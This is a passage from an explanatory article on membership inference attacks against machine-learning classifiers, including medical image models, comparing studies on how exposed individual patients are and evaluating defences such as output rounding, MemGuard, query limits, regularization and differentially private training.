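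A survey like this can show that researchers have mostly attacked easy targets, but not how well the same attacks would work against harder ones. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, by largely the same researchers, provides some evidence on that question. They ran LiRA with 256 shadow models against classifiers of images and shopping records. Stronger measures against overfitting made LiRA much less effective and the target models more accurate. Starting from a model pretrained on a large general dataset weakened the attack further.

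The same study criticizes most tests for setting the threshold using the target's scores on records whose membership the researchers already know, which an outsider can't do. When the attacker instead took the threshold from shadow models and at most 10% of records were members, precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower. An attacker with enough auxiliary data could partly avoid this problem by checking the threshold on known non-members, but measuring an FPR of 0.1% would take thousands of non-members.

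The records that LiRA flagged as members also changed when the researchers repeated the training with different random choices. The study cites an earlier comparison of six attacks, in which two runs of the same attack typically had a Jaccard overlap (the number of records both runs flagged divided by the number either run flagged) below 0.4 at an FPR of 0.1%. If each run flagged 100 records, an overlap that low would mean they had at most 57 records in common. Rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable than the sets of flagged records.

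The review's first condition is the most debatable. Jebreel and colleagues argue that if a training set covers a whole population, everyone already knows who is in it, and if it doesn't, a person can always claim that the matching record belongs to someone else. This is convincing when the attacker knows only a few details about the person, but less so when the attacker has the person's own X-ray, which is unique. The review also accepts that membership alone can be a privacy violation, as with an addiction treatment programme, and that uncertain results may give an attacker leads to investigate. An employer, for example, might act on a 60% suspicion.

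### The case that averages hide the risk

In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, Knolle and colleagues asked how exposed each patient is. They used seven medical collections: chest X-rays from two hospitals, mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each collection they trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, and took the usual precautions against overfitting.

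Every record was therefore a member for about 100 models and a non-member for the other 100. The researchers fitted a bell curve to the log-odds from each group and calculated an AUC for that single record:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

This gives an AUC of 0.98 for the record in the worked LiRA example. A patient's score is the highest AUC among that patient's records, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient is in the training set.

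Taking the highest score favours scores inflated by chance. But with 100 models in each group, a record that leaks nothing would have an expected AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.04, so the scores near 1 in the main result must come from real leakage.

Across all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but every collection contained a small group of highly exposed patients. The size of this group depended strongly on model size. On 16,523 skin photographs, no patient had a score of 0.95 or more with the smallest network. With larger networks, the share of patients at or above that score rose to one in 10,000, then one in 1,000, then one in ten. The larger networks also diagnosed skin conditions better, but all of them used settings tuned for the smallest one, so separate tuning might have reduced the leakage. The network that exposed one patient in ten had been pre-trained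 on more than 14 million ordinary photographs, so pre-training does not guarantee protection.

Even a score of 0.95 leaves an attacker with considerable uncertainty. If both bell curves have the same width, that score corresponds to a TPR of about 22% at an FPR of 0.1%. If each record starts with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being in the training set, the attacker would be right about 69% of the time when claiming that a record was in it.

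The most exposed records came disproportionately from small groups. Knolle and colleagues compared the make-up of the most exposed 1% of records in each collection with that of the whole collection. Among the emergency department records, Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, 126% more often. Among the mammograms, those with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models predicted only breast density and were not given the tumour findings. Group size explained only part of the pattern, as its correlation with exposure was weak to moderate.

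Some patients were still exposed when the attacker had only part of their record, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. This partly answers the objection that attackers would need to know too much.

The study ran LiRA and RMIA with ordinary shadow models, which the paper calls reference models. No attack used a substitute model, so the results don't show whether copying the target would expose more patients. The individual scores also assume that the attacker knows how models behave with and without each record, much as a well-equipped adaptive attacker would. An attacker with fewer models or different data would do worse.

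Most of the seven collections come from broad groups of patients, and learning that someone once had a chest X-ray at a large hospital may do little harm. Knolle and colleagues give a more worrying example, a model that uses blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work. They did not attack this model, but membership in its training set would reveal that a person has cancer. Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that the risk grows as the group of patients in the training set becomes more specific.

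The critical review and the *Nature* study disagree more about whose risk matters than about the measurements. An attack can be unreliable over a long list of people and still work well against a few of them. The instability of LiRA's accusations doesn't contradict this, because Knolle and colleagues averaged over 200 models to find the most consistently exposed patients.

### Returning less information

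The simplest defence is to return less detail. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a 2026 review, describes truncating or rounding the probabilities so that the attacker can't see small differences in confidence. Hiding only the logits barely helps, since IMIA identified just three more CIFAR-10 members with logits than with probabilities.

Li and Zhang tested MemGuard, a defence that adds misleading noise to the probabilities. The table gives AUCs for the two targets they had used to compare their label-only attacks.

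| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MemGuard | Face, no defence | Face, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses probabilities | 0.866 | 0.515 | 0.755 | 0.513 |
| Transfer attack, with a substitute | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Boundary attack | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

MemGuard reduced the attack that uses probabilities to little better than guessing, but had no effect on the two attacks that use only labels. Returning only labels would also fail against those two attacks, since they need nothing else from the target. It would still withhold the target's probabilities, which IMIA needs to score each suspected record.

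### Limiting queries

Limiting queries can weaken attacks that use substitutes, which need thousands of answers before they are useful. In Li and Zhang's tests and in *LoMime*, substitutes with fewer answers to learn from gave weaker attacks. Li and Zhang argue that limiting queries would probably not work, but their conclusion does not carry over from the boundary attack to substitutes. Against their most overfitted targets, the boundary attack had an AUC of 0.823 on CIFAR-10 and 0.927 on CIFAR-100 after only 131 queries per record.

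A query limit would be hard to enforce against someone with several accounts. The queries used to build a substitute can also be ordinary records, which look like normal use, unlike the many slightly altered versions of the same record that a boundary search sends. A strict limit might lead attackers to use ordinary shadow models instead, which need as few as one query per suspected record. In their attack on the X-ray models, Knolle and colleagues used other suspected records as the comparison data that RMIA requires, so they needed no extra queries.

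### Reducing overfitting

Regularization discourages a model from fitting its training records too closely. Besides dropout, common forms are weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the records.

Li and Zhang tested several kinds of regularization, each at three strengths, on a CIFAR-10 model trained on 1,500 images. Both of their attacks still worked against most of these defenses. Only the strongest penalties on the parameters reduced the leakage, and they made the model much less accurate. Data augmentation reduced overfitting but not leakage, perhaps because the model memorized the altered images along with the originals.

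The later LiRA study found that regularization helped both privacy and accuracy. Li and Zhang's results probably differed because their target model had very little data to learn from. Its generalization gap was about 41 points, which moderate regularization could hardly close. The LiRA study also combined several techniques, including rotated and recoloured pictures, mixtures of two pictures, dropout and weight decay.

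A model's owner can check for overfitting without running an attack, by comparing the average loss on test data with that on training data. But an average can hide individuals who are highly exposed. Knolle and colleagues found such patients even in models trained with weight decay and early selection of the best version.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model. Suppose two training sets differ in a single record. For every possible set of outcomes S, private training must satisfy

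Pr[model from the first set is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model from the second set is in S] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller budget means stronger protection. For an attack on any one record, it follows that

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

If δ is negligible, a privacy budget of 1 limits the TPR to 0.27% at an FPR of 0.1%. A budget of 4 allows up to 5.5%, and a budget of 31 sets no meaningful limit. The guarantee covers anything the attacker computes from the model's answers, so an attacker cannot exceed these limits by building more substitutes or more faithful ones.

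At each training step, DP-SGD, the usual method for differentially private training, clips each record's adjustment to the model to a maximum size, then adds random noise to the total. Du and colleagues tested the non-adaptive IMIA against CIFAR-10 models trained this way.

| Training | Privacy budget | Model's accuracy | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 90.4% | 3.42% |
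| Clipping without noise | Unlimited | 81.5% | 1.57% |
| Noise level 0.2 | Over 1,000 | 49.8% | 0.32% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 31 | 37.6% | 0.15% |
| Noise level 1.0 | 4 | 32.1% | 0.12% |

Clipping alone more than halved the share of members the attack found, although it gives no formal guarantee. With a privacy budget of 31, the attack did only slightly better than guessing, which would find 0.1% of members. The formal guarantee is meaningless at that budget, so it can't explain this result. In practice, noise can hide individual records at levels far too low to give a useful guarantee, and a model that is right only 38% of the time has also learned little that could leak.

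These figures probably exaggerate how much accuracy private training has to lose today. Du and colleagues had only 10,000 training pictures and used the same clipping limit throughout. Knolle and colleagues cite studies of medical images, photographs and language models in which strong guarantees reduced accuracy only a little. In their own tests on electrocardiograms and mammograms, smaller budgets reduced the exposure of individual patients. At a budget of 1, however, some patients were more exposed than the formal limit allowed, because the guarantee protected single records and many patients had several. Protecting all of a patient's records as one unit would solve this.

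Physics World reports that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy. Jebreel and colleagues think that most model owners don't need it. They argue that privacy budgets small enough to give meaningful protection still reduce accuracy too much, and that even a 1% drop could have serious consequences in diagnosing rare diseases. They prefer training on a random sample of the population, so that nobody can be sure who is in it, or replacing unusual values with artificial ones.

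Knolle and colleagues favour private training but expect some conflict between privacy and accuracy, especially for rare diseases. A model may need to fit unusual records closely to diagnose similar patients later. Private training limits the influence of those records, which protects the patients who are most exposed but could make the model less useful to people like them.
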